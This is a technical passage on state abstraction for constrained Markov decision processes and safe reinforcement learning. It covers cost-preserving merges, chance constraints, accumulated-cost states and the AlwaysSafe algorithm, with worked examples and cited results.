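### The same mean with a different distribution

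The two models can have exactly the same expected cost but different chances of a large total cost. Suppose a fair coin toss sets a bit to 0 or 1 before the episode, and the bit never changes. The agent sees the bit and acts twice, each time choosing between an action that costs 1 and an action that costs 0. The action that costs 1 earns a reward only when the bit is 1. Since the cost depends only on the action, the cost-preserving abstraction drops the bit and has a single state.

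A sensible policy incurs a cost of 1 at each of the two steps if the bit is 1, and no cost if it is 0. Its total cost is 2 half of the time and 0 otherwise, with a mean of 1. Because the overall probability of incurring the cost is 1/2 at each step, the induced abstract policy incurs it with that probability, and its mean total cost is also 1. But in the abstract model the costs at the two steps are independent, so the total is 2 with probability only 1/4, rather than 1/2.

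The error can also go the other way. Suppose a policy incurs the cost at the first step if the bit is 1 and at the second step if it is 0. It always incurs the cost exactly once, yet it has the same induced abstract policy.

| | Total 0 | Total 1 | Total 2 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model, pay at both steps if the bit is 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Full model, pay at step 1 if the bit is 1, at step 2 if it is 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
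| Abstract model, induced policy for both | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1 |

No single correction to the abstract figure of 1/4 would be right for both policies. Summing occupancies within blocks preserves the probability of each payment, which is all the expected cost depends on. The probability of paying twice also depends on how the payments are correlated, and the hidden bit correlates them. The discrepancy grows with the horizon. With ten steps, the first policy pays every time with probability 1/2 in the full model, but its induced abstract policy does so with probability 1/1024.

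### Adding the accumulated cost to the state

We can fix this by including the cost so far in the abstract state, which becomes a pair $(\bar{s}, c)$, where $c$ starts at 0 and increases by $\bar{C}(\bar{s}, a)$ whenever the agent takes action $a$. If we add the same variable to the full model, we can merge $(s_1, c)$ and $(s_2, c)$ whenever we could merge $s_1$ and $s_2$, because each action has the same cost in both states and so changes $c$ by the same amount. The result on induced policies therefore applies to the enlarged models. At every step, including the end of the episode, each combination of block and accumulated cost has the same probability in both models, so the whole distribution of total cost is also the same.

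In the coin example, the accumulated cost after the first step reveals the bit. Under the first policy, an agent that has incurred a cost once must have a bit of 1, so under the new induced policy it always incurs a cost again, and an agent that has incurred no cost continues to incur none. The probability of incurring a cost twice is 1/2, which is correct. Under the second policy, an agent that has incurred a cost once never incurs one again.

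Tracking accumulated cost makes the model larger. If each action costs either 0 or 1, the accumulated cost has at most $H + 1$ values, and the number of abstract states grows by at most that factor. With arbitrary costs, the number of different totals can grow exponentially with the horizon. Rounding each step's cost up to a multiple of some unit keeps the number manageable, but the resulting probability of exceeding a threshold can be too high, though never too low. McMahan reports that, for deterministic policies, even finding one policy that satisfies a single chance constraint (a limit on the probability of some bad outcome) is NP-hard.

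Tracking the remaining budget works equally well. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use this variable to turn a limit on the total into a limit on each step. If costs are never negative, the total stays within the budget exactly when no step costs more than what is left. *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP* (2025) also adds a budget variable to the state, for models whose transition probabilities are uncertain, and notes that computation depends on the size of the enlarged state space.

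Recent work on joint chance constraints shows another use for an accumulated-cost state. A joint chance constraint requires the whole trajectory to stay safe with at least a given probability. *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies* (2023) solves the standard problem, which is to minimise an expected cost, such as battery use, subject to that constraint. The expected cost includes failed episodes, so a controller can lower it by incurring less cost when it fails. For example, a delivery robot that must succeed 60 per cent of the time can save energy by staying put in the other 40 per cent.

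*Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (Schmid, Miller and colleagues, 2026) removes this incentive by letting the optimiser give each episode a weight between 0 and 1, and counting the episode's cost and safety in proportion to that weight. Unsafe episodes then get a weight of 0. The right weight depends on the history only through whether the episode was safe and what it cost. Schmid and colleagues therefore represent failure by a state that the agent can never leave and add the accumulated cost to the state. They prove that this leaves the probability of every history unchanged, and the problem becomes an ordinary CMDP.

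They tested the method on a simulated robot that had 15 steps to reach a target without hitting obstacles. The required success probability was 0.6. In a course with a narrow slit between obstacles, the two controllers had the following average costs over 1,000 simulated episodes.

| | Standard controller | Controller of Schmid and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| All episodes | 9.46 | 11.39 |
| Successful episodes | 16.23 | 14.31 |
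| Failed episodes | 0.68 | 6.75 |

The standard controller has the lower average cost overall only because its failed episodes have almost no cost. Its successful episodes have higher costs. Adding the accumulated cost to the state, at 225 levels, increased the model from 2,500 grid cells to about 560,000 states. At that size, each run of the inner optimisation took between 80 and 110 seconds.

### The probability of entering an unsafe state

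Some probabilities need far less memory than a running total. The probability of an event is the expected value of a quantity that equals 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) uses this to train robot controllers under a constraint on the expected value of any bounded function of the whole trajectory, which covers both total costs and collision probabilities. For an abstract model, the quantity must be a sum of costs for individual steps, because occupancies determine the expected values of such sums but not of trajectory functions in general.

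The probability of ever entering an unsafe state can take this form. Castellano, Bazerque and Mallada (2020), in *Assured RL*, assume that an episode ends at the first damage, so there can be at most one damaging step. The events "the first damage happens at step 1", "the first damage happens at step 2" and so on exclude each other, so their probabilities add up:

$$\Pr(\text{damage at some step}) = \sum_t \Pr(\text{first damage at step } t) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t D_t\Big],$$

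where $D_t$ is 1 if the first damage happens at step $t$ and 0 otherwise. The right-hand side is an expected total cost.

If the episode continues after a violation, the model needs an extra bit to record whether one has already happened. *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* (Cordiano, He and De Schutter, 2026) uses a variable that is 1 until the first unsafe state and 0 from then on. The cost is the drop in this variable, so only the first violation adds to it. The policy may also need this bit, because later violations add no cost. With the bit in the state, an abstraction that preserves this cost gives the exact probability of a violation.

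The cost function determines what the expected cost measures. The earlier cost function for the electric taxi assigns a cost of 1 to every action taken with an empty battery, so the expected cost is the expected number of steps the taxi spends stranded. For the taxi at (0, 1) with one unit of charge, that number is 9, while the probability of running out is 1. To make the expected cost equal this probability, we can set the cost of each action taken before the battery is empty to the probability that the action empties it, and set all later costs to 0. The abstract model needs no extra bit for this taxi because it already contains the battery level and the coordinates, and an empty battery stays empty.

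Counting every unsafe step still gives a sound bound on the chance of ever being unsafe. Wachi and colleagues explain that this chance is at most the expected number of unsafe steps, by Boole's inequality (the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities). Averaging over time instead can be misleading. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) relaxes a chance constraint to a condition on the average probability of being safe at each step, and notes that this condition is necessary for safety but not sufficient. An agent that is safe with probability 0.99 at each of 100 steps, independently, stays safe throughout with a probability of only about 0.37.

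When the budget is zero, the limit on average cost also applies to each episode. Costs are never negative, so an expected cost of zero means that every episode has zero cost, except possibly with probability zero. If the cost marks every violation, an expected cost of zero in the abstract model therefore shows that the full policy never violates the constraint. Castellano and colleagues aim for this kind of guarantee because they consider constraints on expected sums unsatisfactory for safety-critical applications.

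### Large totals and particular starting states

With a positive budget, the expected cost on its own still says something about bad episodes. By Markov's inequality, a total cost $T$ that is never negative satisfies

$$\Pr(T \geq x) \leq \frac{V_C^\pi}{x}$$

for any $x > 0$, since each episode with a total of at least $x$ contributes at least $x$ to the average. In the coin example, a mean of 1 implies that the chance of paying 2 is at most 1/2. The first full policy has exactly that chance. So although the abstract model's own probability of paying 2 is wrong, the bound that follows from its mean is correct.

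A designer can use the inequality to choose a budget. Any budget under 0.05 keeps the probability of a total cost of 5 or more below 1 per cent. Such a budget can be very conservative. A policy that costs exactly 1 in every episode never reaches 5, but its expected cost is more than 20 times the budget. Mestres and colleagues note more generally that a constraint on cumulative cost can imply a chance constraint without being equivalent to it.

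*Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) likewise treats limits on the expected total and limits on the probability of a high total as separate kinds of constraint. One example is an electric car that must reach a charging station before its battery runs out. If half the trips use 20 per cent of the battery's capacity and the other half would need 120 per cent, the average is 70 per cent, which is within capacity, but the car runs out of charge on half its trips.

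The expected cost also averages over starting states. Suppose an episode of the six-state example started at the second step, in $s_{10}$ with probability 0.9 and in $s_{11}$ with probability 0.1. The best policy would still have an expected cost of 0.1 overall, but its expected cost would be 1/9 from $s_{10}$ and 0 from $s_{11}$. If the budget has to hold from each starting state, the designer needs a separate constraint for each one. Running the abstract model once per starting block is not enough here, because $s_{10}$ and $s_{11}$ are in the same block. It is enough for a block-constant policy, which has the same expected cost from every state in a block. For other policies, the designer can compare the bound $U(\bar{s}, 1)$ with the budget in every starting block, because the bound holds for each state in the block separately.

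### Errors that both models share

The equality compares one model with another, so it cannot reveal a mistake that is in both. Suppose the designer of the six-state example sets the cost of $a$ in $s_{10}$ to 1 when the wear it causes should count as 1.5. The full model and the abstract model both give the best policy an expected cost of 0.1, but the true figure is 0.15. The same problem arises if the cost function leaves out a kind of harm. The ancestor construction starts from the variables in the cost function, so it will also drop variables that matter only for the missing harm.

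A missing variable is easier to find if the full model contains it, because some policy or pair of merged states will then show a difference between the abstract and full models. If the full model leaves it out too, comparing them will not reveal the omission. For example, a model of the overheating robot arm that tracks only how often the motor has run may be accurate in a cool workshop and wrong in a hot one, but no calculation with either model would show this if both leave out air temperature. Simão and colleagues state that their guarantees require the safety-relevant model to be known.

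Fitting the model to past data does not remove the problem either, because the data depend on the policy that produced them. Suppose a taxi uses one unit of charge per move when empty and two with a passenger, but the model does not track whether it has a passenger. If past drivers carried a passenger on a fifth of their moves, the fitted consumption is 1.2 units per move, correct on average for those drivers. A new policy that finds more customers and carries a passenger on three fifths of its moves will use 1.6 on average.

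## How checking a policy differs from speeding up planning

Most research on abstract models aims to save time by planning in the small model and applying the result to the full one, so the planner never has to solve the full model. The agent then acts as the abstract policy prescribes for its current block, which makes its policy block-constant.

The saving usually comes at the expense of reward, so the theory tries to bound the loss. Exact merging gives no saving where no two situations are exactly alike, as Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, point out. They merge states that are only roughly alike and bound how far the resulting policy falls short of the optimum. Rosas separates two sources of error in problems where rewards $t$ steps ahead count for $\gamma^t$ as much as immediate ones. The values computed in the abstraction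 differ from the optimal values by at most

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\big(\text{learning error} + \text{abstraction error}\big).$$

The learning error measures how far the planner is from solving the abstract problem. The abstraction error measures how differently actions behave in states that the abstraction groups together. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and both errors at 0.01, the bound is 0.2. Rosas recommends starting with a coarse abstraction and refining it once the learning error has fallen to the level of the abstraction error, because beyond that point more planning at the same resolution gains little.

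### What planning methods preserve

Abstractions built for planning differ in what they preserve about the full model. *Speeding Up Planning in Markov Decision Processes via Automatically Constructed Abstractions* (Isaza, Szepesvári and colleagues, 2012) studies stochastic shortest-path problems, in which an agent must reach a goal at the lowest expected cost. Cost is the objective, and there is no separate budget. The paper's program groups states in pairs, then looks for options, which are small policies that take the agent from one pair to a neighbouring pair. It keeps an option only if the option's expected cost and chance of success are nearly the same from both states of the pair, and otherwise splits the pair. The options it keeps are the abstract actions.

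The error bound has two terms. One grows with the differences in cost-to-go between states in the same group, and the other grows with the mismatch between the costs and transitions of the full policy and those of the abstract policy. Both also grow with the expected time to the goal.

The program builds the abstraction once, in roughly $n/100$ seconds for a grid of $n$ cells, and reuses it for many goals. With typical settings, Isaza and colleagues found solutions on grids about 30 times faster than an exact solver, at about 1.25 times the optimal cost. On a simulated river with a current, they found solutions about 800 times faster, at about 1.4 times the optimal cost.

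Much of the speed comes from the abstract model treating every option as certain to succeed, a simplification that would be dangerous in a safety check. On the test grids, a single move went in the intended direction only 70 per cent of the time. Isaza and colleagues also tried removing chance from the full model without merging any states. This alone cut the solution time to less than 1 per cent of the original, with only a small loss of quality. A model with the wrong probabilities can evidently still give good routes, but it can't be used to estimate how likely the agent is to drift into a hazard.

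Homomorphisms preserve much more. An MDP homomorphism has a map $\phi$ on states and, for each state $s$, a map $\alpha_s$ from full actions to abstract ones, such that

$$\bar{R}(\phi(s), \alpha_s(a)) = R(s, a), \qquad \bar{P}(\bar{s}' \mid \phi(s), \alpha_s(a)) = \sum_{s' \in \phi^{-1}(\bar{s}')} P(s' \mid s, a).$$

The action maps allow the electric taxi's mirror-image states to be merged, since moving right in one and moving up in the other can both become the abstract action "move to the charger". An optimal abstract policy then translates back into an optimal full policy, in which the agent takes whichever full action corresponds to the abstract one in its current state. Ravindran and Barto extended the idea to problems where actions vary in duration.

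If we replace reward with cost in the first equation, a homomorphism also works as an exact check. The proof for induced policies still applies once we sum the occupancies of all pairs $(s, a)$ that map to the same abstract pair. A learned homomorphism is less dependable. In *Plannable Approximations to MDP Homomorphisms*, van der Pol, Kipf and colleagues (2020) train neural networks to find the maps and prove that the result is a homomorphism of a deterministic MDP if the training loss falls to zero on all state-action pairs. They also note that their loss never quite reaches zero. This may not matter much for planning, since one can test how well the policy does, but a check requires knowing the size of the remaining error.

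*Realizable Abstractions* (Cipollone, Iocchi and Leonetti, 2025) preserves what the agent can do. If the abstract model has a high probability of moving from one block to another, some option in the full model must make that move with high probability and in few steps. The chance of reaching a given next block can depend on where the agent entered the current one, so the abstract model also takes the previous block into account. The learner finds each option by solving a small CMDP. Any abstract policy then translates into a near-optimal full policy made of these options. This guarantees that a good full policy exists and gives a way to find it, but it does not give the cost of a policy that someone else has already computed.

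Abstraction heuristics are closer to checking, because the planner still computes its policy in the full model. The abstract model provides a lower bound on the cost of reaching the goal from each state, which a search algorithm uses to avoid unpromising states. The bound holds because every solution in the full model has an equivalent in the abstract model, which may also contain cheaper ones. Klößner, Seipp and Steinmetz, in *Cartesian Abstractions and Saturated Cost Partitioning in Probabilistic Planning*, build such models by repeated refinement. They start with one abstract state, compute an optimal abstract policy and try to follow it in the full model. The attempt can fail because an action is unavailable, an outcome leads to the wrong abstract state or the policy stops short of the goal. Each failure shows which abstract state to split. If the attempt succeeds, the abstract cost equals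 the true optimal cost.

Like the lowest expected costs $m(\bar{s}, t)$, these bounds can show that no policy can meet a budget. But a bound of 7 would not show whether a particular policy meets a budget of 8, because that policy might use 7 units of charge or 20.

### The ordering of abstraction types

*Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) puts the kinds of state merging into a single order. It uses the action value $Q^\pi(s, a)$, the expected total reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following policy $\pi$. $Q^*$ is the same quantity when the agent acts optimally after taking $a$.

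| Type of abstraction | What merged states have in common |
|---|---|
| Model-irrelevance | each action's reward and its probability of reaching each block |
| $Q^\pi$-irrelevance | each action's value, under every policy |
| $Q^*$-irrelevance | each action's value when the agent acts optimally afterwards |
| $a^*$-irrelevance | an optimal action and its value |
| $\pi^*$-irrelevance | an optimal action |

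Each condition implies the one below it, so the types further down allow more states to be merged. The ordering holds only if "every policy" in the second row means every block-constant policy. Even under model-irrelevance, a policy that distinguishes between merged states can give an action different values in those states if the action leads to different members of the next block.

Planning can use any abstraction type down to the fourth row. *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* reports that an optimal abstract policy is also optimal in the full model for the first four types, but not always for the fifth. Its test problem is a grid world whose state also includes a colour and a counter, each with $d$ possible values. The $Q^*$ abstraction keeps the colour and both coordinates, because the colour affects the value of one action. That action is never the best one, so the $a^*$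 abstraction keeps only the coordinates. The $\pi^*$ abstraction keeps only one coordinate, and planning with it gives a suboptimal policy. With $d = 10$, the full model has 100 states for each location, the $Q^*$ abstraction has 10, and the $a^*$ abstraction has one.

The fourth type, the $a^*$ abstraction, is already less reliable for learning. Q-learning, which estimates action values from experience, may fail to converge with it if the agent changes its behaviour while learning.

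To see which types can support a safety check, replace reward by cost throughout the table, so that "optimal" means cheapest. Model-irrelevance then becomes the cost-preserving condition, which suffices for any policy. $Q^\pi$-irrelevance suffices too. Let $\pi$ be a full policy, $\bar{\pi}$ its induced abstract policy, and $Q_C^{\bar{\pi}}$ the expected cost of taking an action and then following $\bar{\pi}$. Switching from $\bar{\pi}$ to $\pi$ one step at a time gives

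$$V_C^\pi - V_C^{\bar{\pi}} = \sum_{t=1}^{H} \sum_{s} \mu_t(s) \sum_a \big[\pi(a \mid s, t) - \bar{\pi}(a \mid \phi(s), t)\big]\, Q_C^{\bar{\pi}}(s, a, t).$$

If $Q_C^{\bar{\pi}}$ has the same value throughout each block, we can take it outside the sum over the block's states. For each action, the sum then reduces to the probability that $\pi$ takes it in that block minus the probability that $\bar{\pi}$ would, given the same chance of being in the block. This difference is zero by the definition of $\bar{\pi}$. The abstract model also gives $\bar{\pi}$ the right cost, because the action values it averages within each block are equal.

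The argument uses the action values of only one policy, $\bar{\pi}$. So to check a single fixed policy, merged states need to agree only on the action values of its induced policy (or of the policy itself, if it is block-constant). This can allow far more merging than a check that has to work for any policy allows. But the blocks are hard to find, because they depend on the costs that the check is supposed to calculate. *Off-policy Evaluation with Deeply-abstracted States* (2024) faces this problem when estimating a policy's value from data that another policy generated. It defines conditions for one given policy, notes that there is no clear way to find abstractions that satisfy them, and uses conditions on the model instead.

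The last three types do not suffice, even with cost in place of reward. $Q^*$-irrelevance preserves the lowest achievable cost, so it can show whether a budget is achievable, but it can misjudge any policy that does not minimise cost. Suppose the first action costs 0 in both $s$ and $s'$. It leads from $s$ to a state where action $a$ costs 0 and action $b$ costs 1, and from $s'$ to a state where both actions cost 0. The lowest achievable cost is 0 from both $s$ and $s'$, so the abstraction merges them. A policy that always chooses $b$ incurs a cost of 1 from $s$ and 0 from $s'$. If every episode starts in $s$, the policy's true cost is 1, but a model that weights the two states equally gives 0.5.

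### A merge that preserves reward but not cost

Even the strictest type in the table is unsafe if the designer applies it to rewards and then uses the model to check costs. Consider an episode with one action, which starts in state $u$ or state $v$ with probability 1/2 each. Action $a$ earns 1 in both states, and action $b$ earns nothing. The two states have the same rewards and lead to the same place, so all five types allow the merge, and a planner with no budget loses nothing by it. But $a$ costs 0 in $u$ and 1 in $v$. ($b$ is free in both.)

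The true expected cost of always taking $a$ is 0.5. An abstract model with equal weights on $u$ and $v$ gives the same value, but a model with a weight of 0.1 on $v$ gives 0.1. If the budget is 0.2, the policy passes a check with the second model even though its true expected cost is two and a half times the budget. The mistake can't be detected from the reward, because the abstract reward is 1 whatever the weights.

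Weighting states by how often the agent is in them doesn't fully fix the model. A policy that chooses $a$ in $v$ and $b$ in $u$ chooses $a$ half the time, so the equal-weight model gives it a cost of 0.25. Its true cost is 0.5, because it chooses $a$ only in $v$, where $a$ has a higher cost. With a budget of 0.3, the policy would pass the check even though its true cost is over the budget.

Once there is a budget, the merge also lowers the best achievable reward. With a budget of 0.2, the best full policy always takes $a$ in $u$ and takes it in $v$ with probability 0.4, for an expected reward of 0.7. A block-constant policy has to take $a$ with the same probability in both states. Even with the right weights, the budget limits that probability to 0.4, so the expected reward is at most 0.4.

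### Constrained problems in which the abstract model does the planning

Abstraction can still speed up constrained planning if the designer controls the error in the costs as well as in the rewards. Saldi (2018), in *Finite-State Approximations to Discounted and Average Cost Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, does this for problems with continuous states, such as the water level in a reservoir. He places a finite grid over the state space and assigns each state to its nearest grid point. The objective, the constrained costs and the transition probabilities at a grid point are averages over the states assigned to it. The planner solves the finite CMDP, and in each state the agent follows the resulting policy for the nearest grid point.

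Saldi proves that the optimal value of the finite problem approaches that of the original as the grid gets finer. He points out that earlier work on such problems proved this but did not show that the finite models' policies satisfy the original constraints. The values can converge even if every finite model's policy violates those constraints. For example, if every grid with spacing $1/n$ understates cost by $1/n$, a policy whose cost equals the limit in the finite model exceeds the limit by $1/n$ in the original problem.

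Saldi also shows how to compute near-optimal policies for the original problem under a stronger continuity condition on the transition probabilities. He assumes that at least one policy stays strictly below every limit, which leaves room for error. For example, if the finite model understates cost by at most 0.03, planning with a limit of 0.17 guarantees a true cost of at most 0.2.

These methods also need different mathematics from most work on faster planning. The usual technique, dynamic programming, finds the best action in each state separately, given the values of later states. Saldi notes that this approach does not always work under constraints. A budget covers the whole episode, so the best action in one state depends on how much of the budget the agent uses in others. For discounted costs, he uses linear programs instead.

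### Lost reward, false passes and size

The different uses of an abstract model compare as follows.

| Use | What passes between the models | Most harmful error | Where the planner works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster planning | a policy, from abstract to full | a large loss of reward | abstract model |
| Guiding a search | lower bounds on cost, from abstract to full | a bound that is too high, so that the search can miss the best policy | the part of the full model that the search visits |
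| Checking a policy | a policy's behaviour in each block, from full to abstract | a false pass, when the estimated cost is within budget and the true cost is not | full model |

An abstract model used to speed up planning only has to rank actions correctly. If it overstates the reward of every action by 5 at every step, the best policy is still the best. Checking a policy, however, depends on the actual values. A model that understates cost by 0.1 at each of 20 steps understates the total by 2, which can let a policy that clearly exceeds its budget pass the check. Overstating cost is less serious. The designer may reject a good policy and lose some reward, but the agent stays within budget.

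The two uses also differ in how much computation they save. Suppose the full model has 1,000 states, the abstract model has 10, and both have 4 actions and 20 steps. Planning in the full model by linear programming needs an occupancy variable for each combination of state, action and step, which makes 1,000 × 4 × 20 = 80,000 variables. Planning in the abstract model alone needs only 10 × 4 × 20 = 800. To check safety, Simão and colleagues add the abstract variables to the full program, for a total of 80,800. That is 1 per cent more than ordinary full planning needs and about a hundred times as many as abstract planning needs, so adding the check does not make planning faster.

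Once the abstract policy is available, checking it takes little computation. Calculating its expected cost requires at most 10 × 4 × 20 × 10 = 8,000 multiplications of a transition probability by a later cost. The same calculation in the full model can require up to 80 million, but it requires far fewer if most transitions are impossible.

### When a separate check is worth having

The clearest case is when nobody knows the full transition probabilities. In the example above, the full model has almost 4 million independent probabilities, while the abstract model has 360. An engineer might know those 360 from testing a motor or a battery, even if the rest of the environment is still unexplored. Simão and colleagues argue that this matters most for an agent that learns in the real environment. An agent that trains in a simulator can break the constraints there without harm.

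A check can also help when the full model is known but too large to analyse. The planner may have explored only part of the model, or used an approximate method whose cost estimates aren't guaranteed. The abstract model can then give the exact cost of a block-constant policy, or the worst-state bound on the cost of any other policy. For a large block, collecting the policy's action probabilities in every state may be the hard part of computing the bound.

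The third reason is that people can read a small model. A reviewer can check where each of 360 probabilities and 40 costs came from, but it would be impractical to do this for millions. This has some value even when a computer could easily verify the full model, because that verification doesn't test whether the model's numbers are correct.

If the full model is correct, known and small enough to solve, the check adds nothing, because the planner already has the occupancies. The check also doesn't help when every variable affects the cost, as in the cliff example. If a program derived one model from the other, their agreement is weak evidence that either is right. An abstract model that an engineer writes independently is more informative. If the full model gives the taxi a 0.95 chance of completing a move and the engineer's model gives 0.9, at least one of them is wrong, and comparing block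 probabilities will show the discrepancy before the taxi leaves the depot.

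## Planning in the full model with a safety check in the abstract one

An agent that learns in its real environment can't check its policies against the full model, because it is still estimating that model. "AlwaysSafe", by Simão and colleagues, presents an algorithm of the same name for this situation. The agent starts with an exact abstract model of the costs, but it does not know the rewards or the full transition probabilities. It acts for $K$ episodes and updates its estimates during them. Its policy must stay within the budget in every episode, including the first.

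Two totals measure how well the agent does. Write $\pi_k$ for its policy in episode $k$, $\pi^*$ for the best policy within the budget, and $[x]_+$ for the larger of $x$ and 0. Then

$$\text{performance regret} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \big[V_R^{\pi^*} - V_R^{\pi_k}\big]_+, \qquad \text{constraint regret} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \big[V_C^{\pi_k} - \hat{c}\big]_+.$$

In constraint regret, a cost below the budget in one episode does not offset a cost above it in another. With a budget of 0.1, an agent that alternates between policies with costs of 0.05 and 0.15 is within the budget on average, but its constraint regret grows by 0.05 every second episode. Many learning algorithms guarantee only a bound on the average violation over training. *A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes* (2023) calls such bounds problematic for safety-critical problems, because individual policies can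 still exceed the budget.

### Linking the two models in a linear program

If the full model were known, the agent could use the linear program from the earlier derivation, whose unknowns are the full occupancies $y_t(s, a)$ and their block sums $z_t(\bar{s}, a)$. The solver maximises the expected reward, computed from $y$, while keeping the abstract cost, computed from $z$, within the budget.

A learning agent doesn't know the true transition probabilities, so it estimates them by counting how often each transition occurs. Each estimate $\hat{P}(s' \mid s, a)$ has a margin of error $e_P(s, a, s')$, which shrinks as the agent gathers data. The estimates and their margins define a set $\Xi$ of plausible models. The OptCMDP algorithm (Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta, 2020, *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*) picks the most favourable model in this set and follows the best policy for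 it. This optimism makes the agent explore, because it either earns a high reward or collects evidence that the model is wrong.

AlwaysSafe keeps this approach to rewards and transitions. The solver now chooses the transition probabilities as well as the policy, so the flow equations contain products of two unknowns and are no longer linear. The remedy is a further set of unknowns, $x_t(s, a, s')$, for the probability that at step $t$ the agent is in $s$, takes $a$ and moves to $s'$. The program maximises

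$$\sum_{t, s, a} y_t(s, a)\big(\hat{R}(s, a) + e_R(s, a)\big),$$

where $\hat{R}$ is the estimated reward and $e_R$ its margin. The first group of constraints describes the full model:

$$\begin{aligned}
\big(\hat{P}(s' \mid s, a) - e_P(s, a, s')\big)\, y_t(s, a) &\leq x_t(s, a, s') \leq \big(\hat{P}(s' \mid s, a) + e_P(s, a, s')\big)\, y_t(s, a), \\
\sum_{s'} x_t(s, a, s') &= y_t(s, a), \\
\sum_{s^\circ, a^\circ} x_{t-1}(s^\circ, a^\circ, s) &= \sum_a y_t(s, a) \quad \text{for } t > 1.
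\end{aligned}$$

At the first step, the occupancies of each state add up to its initial probability. The second group brings in the abstract model:

$$\begin{aligned}
z_t(\bar{s}, a) &= \sum_{s \in \phi^{-1}(\bar{s})} y_t(s, a), \\
\sum_a z_t(\bar{s}', a) &= \sum_{\bar{s}, a} \bar{P}(\bar{s}' \mid \bar{s}, a)\, z_{t-1}(\bar{s}, a) \quad \text{for } t > 1, \\
\sum_{t, \bar{s}, a} z_t(\bar{s}, a)\, \bar{C}(\bar{s}, a) &\leq \hat{c}.
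\end{aligned}$$

The abstract flow equation is redundant when the full transition probabilities are known, but here they are unknown, and the equation limits which probabilities the solver can assume. Suppose an engineer's tests show that a taxi's moves fail 10 per cent of the time, but the agent has made so few moves that its own data are compatible with no failures. Without the abstract flow equation, the solver could plan as if no move ever failed. OptCMDP has no such equation, so it can plan this way. It doesn't know the costs either, so it plans with the lowest plausible ones.

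The extra unknowns make the program large. With 1,000 states, 4 actions and 20 steps, there are 80 million extra unknowns. If the agent knows in advance that each action can lead to at most 5 states, there are at most 400,000. Simão assumes this kind of knowledge in the experiments to keep the programs small, and notes that for some problems the state space may be too large even to write the program down.

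### A safe policy and an optimistic policy

One solution of the program gives two policies:

$$\pi_A(a \mid s, t) = \frac{z_t(\phi(s), a)}{\sum_{a'} z_t(\phi(s), a')}, \qquad \pi_G(a \mid s, t) = \frac{y_t(s, a)}{\sum_{a'} y_t(s, a')}.$$

The abstract policy $\pi_A$ is block-constant, while the full policy $\pi_G$ (G for "ground", the paper's word for the full model) can distinguish between all states. The formula doesn't determine the action where a denominator is zero. The agent must choose an action for these cases before testing $\pi_G$, because it may reach states in the real environment that the optimistic model rules out.

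*AlwaysSafe* proves that $\pi_A$ stays within the budget in the real environment if the abstraction is cost-preserving, the abstract model is correct and $\Xi$ contains the true full model. The proof uses the result that block-constant policies have the same expected cost in both models. The assumption about $\Xi$ serves only to guarantee that the program has a solution when the budget is achievable. Whenever there is a solution, $\pi_A$ is safe, because any $z$ that satisfies the abstract flow equation is a valid set of abstract occupancies, however wrong the agent's estimates are.

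The full policy has no such protection, because the abstract policy it induces depends on how the agent divides its time among the states in each block, and the solver has calculated that division from a favourable guess.

To see the effect in the six-state example, suppose the agent has estimated $p$, the probability of moving to $s_{10}$, at 0.9 with a margin of 0.1, so it knows only that $p$ lies between 0.8 and 1.0. For simplicity, suppose it also knows the rewards. Under a given $p$, the best policy takes $a$ in $s_{10}$ with probability $0.1/p$ and earns $0.1 + (1 - p)$. This reward is largest when $p$ is smallest, so the solver picks $p = 0.8$. The full policy then takes $a$ with probability $0.1/0.8 = 0.125$, with a predicted cost of 0.1 and a predicted reward of 0.3. If $p$ is really 0.9, the true cost is 0.1125, and this is the overspending policy from the earlier discussion of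 wrong occupancies.

The abstract flow equation can't prevent this, because the three-state model does not contain $p$. But the abstract costs do help. If the agent also had to estimate the cost of $a$, and knew only that it was at least 0.8, the optimistic policy would take $a$ with probability $0.1/(0.8 \times 0.8) \approx 0.156$, and the policy's true cost would be about 0.141.

The abstract policy from the same solution takes $a$ with probability 0.1 in both merged states. Its cost is exactly 0.1 for any $p$, but its reward is only 0.18, compared with 0.20 for the best policy within the budget.

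### Testing the full policy in every plausible model

The first way to combine the two policies is to test $\pi_G$. The agent calculates the highest expected cost $\pi_G$ could have in any model in $\Xi$. If this cost is within the budget, the agent follows $\pi_G$ for the episode. Otherwise, it follows $\pi_A$. Simão and colleagues call the combined policy $\pi_T$. The test accepts or rejects a whole policy, whereas a shield blocks individual actions.

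A second linear program calculates the worst case. It maximises the abstract cost $\sum z_t(\bar{s}, a)\,\bar{C}(\bar{s}, a)$ over all flows within the intervals and keeps the policy fixed through the constraint

$$y_t(s, a) = \pi_G(a \mid s, t) \sum_{a'} y_t(s, a').$$

The solver can choose different transition probabilities at each time step, which can only raise the maximum.

This program leaves out the abstract flow equation, so its worst case may be a model that contradicts what the agent already knows about the costs. This makes the test stricter than it needs to be. Adding the equation would loosen the test, sometimes by a lot, and keep it sound, because the true model satisfies the equation. For example, if the abstraction merges no states, the agent knows the full transition probabilities and could calculate the exact cost of any policy. Without the equation, the program would still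 search through the wide intervals from the agent's data.

In the six-state example, the worst case for $\pi_G$ is $p = 1$, where its cost is 0.125. The policy fails the test, so $\pi_T$ is the abstract policy. More data would not change this as long as any uncertainty about $p$ remains, because the optimistic policy uses the whole budget under the lowest plausible $p$ and exceeds it under every higher value.

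Planning for a smaller budget than the one used in the test leaves some room for error in the estimate of $p$. With a planning budget of 0.09, the full policy passes the test once the highest plausible $p$ is at most 10/9 of the lowest. For an estimate of 0.9, this means a margin of about 0.047 or less. But the agent keeps to the smaller budget even once its estimate of $p$ is exact, and its reward is then only 0.19.

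### Tightening the budget step by step

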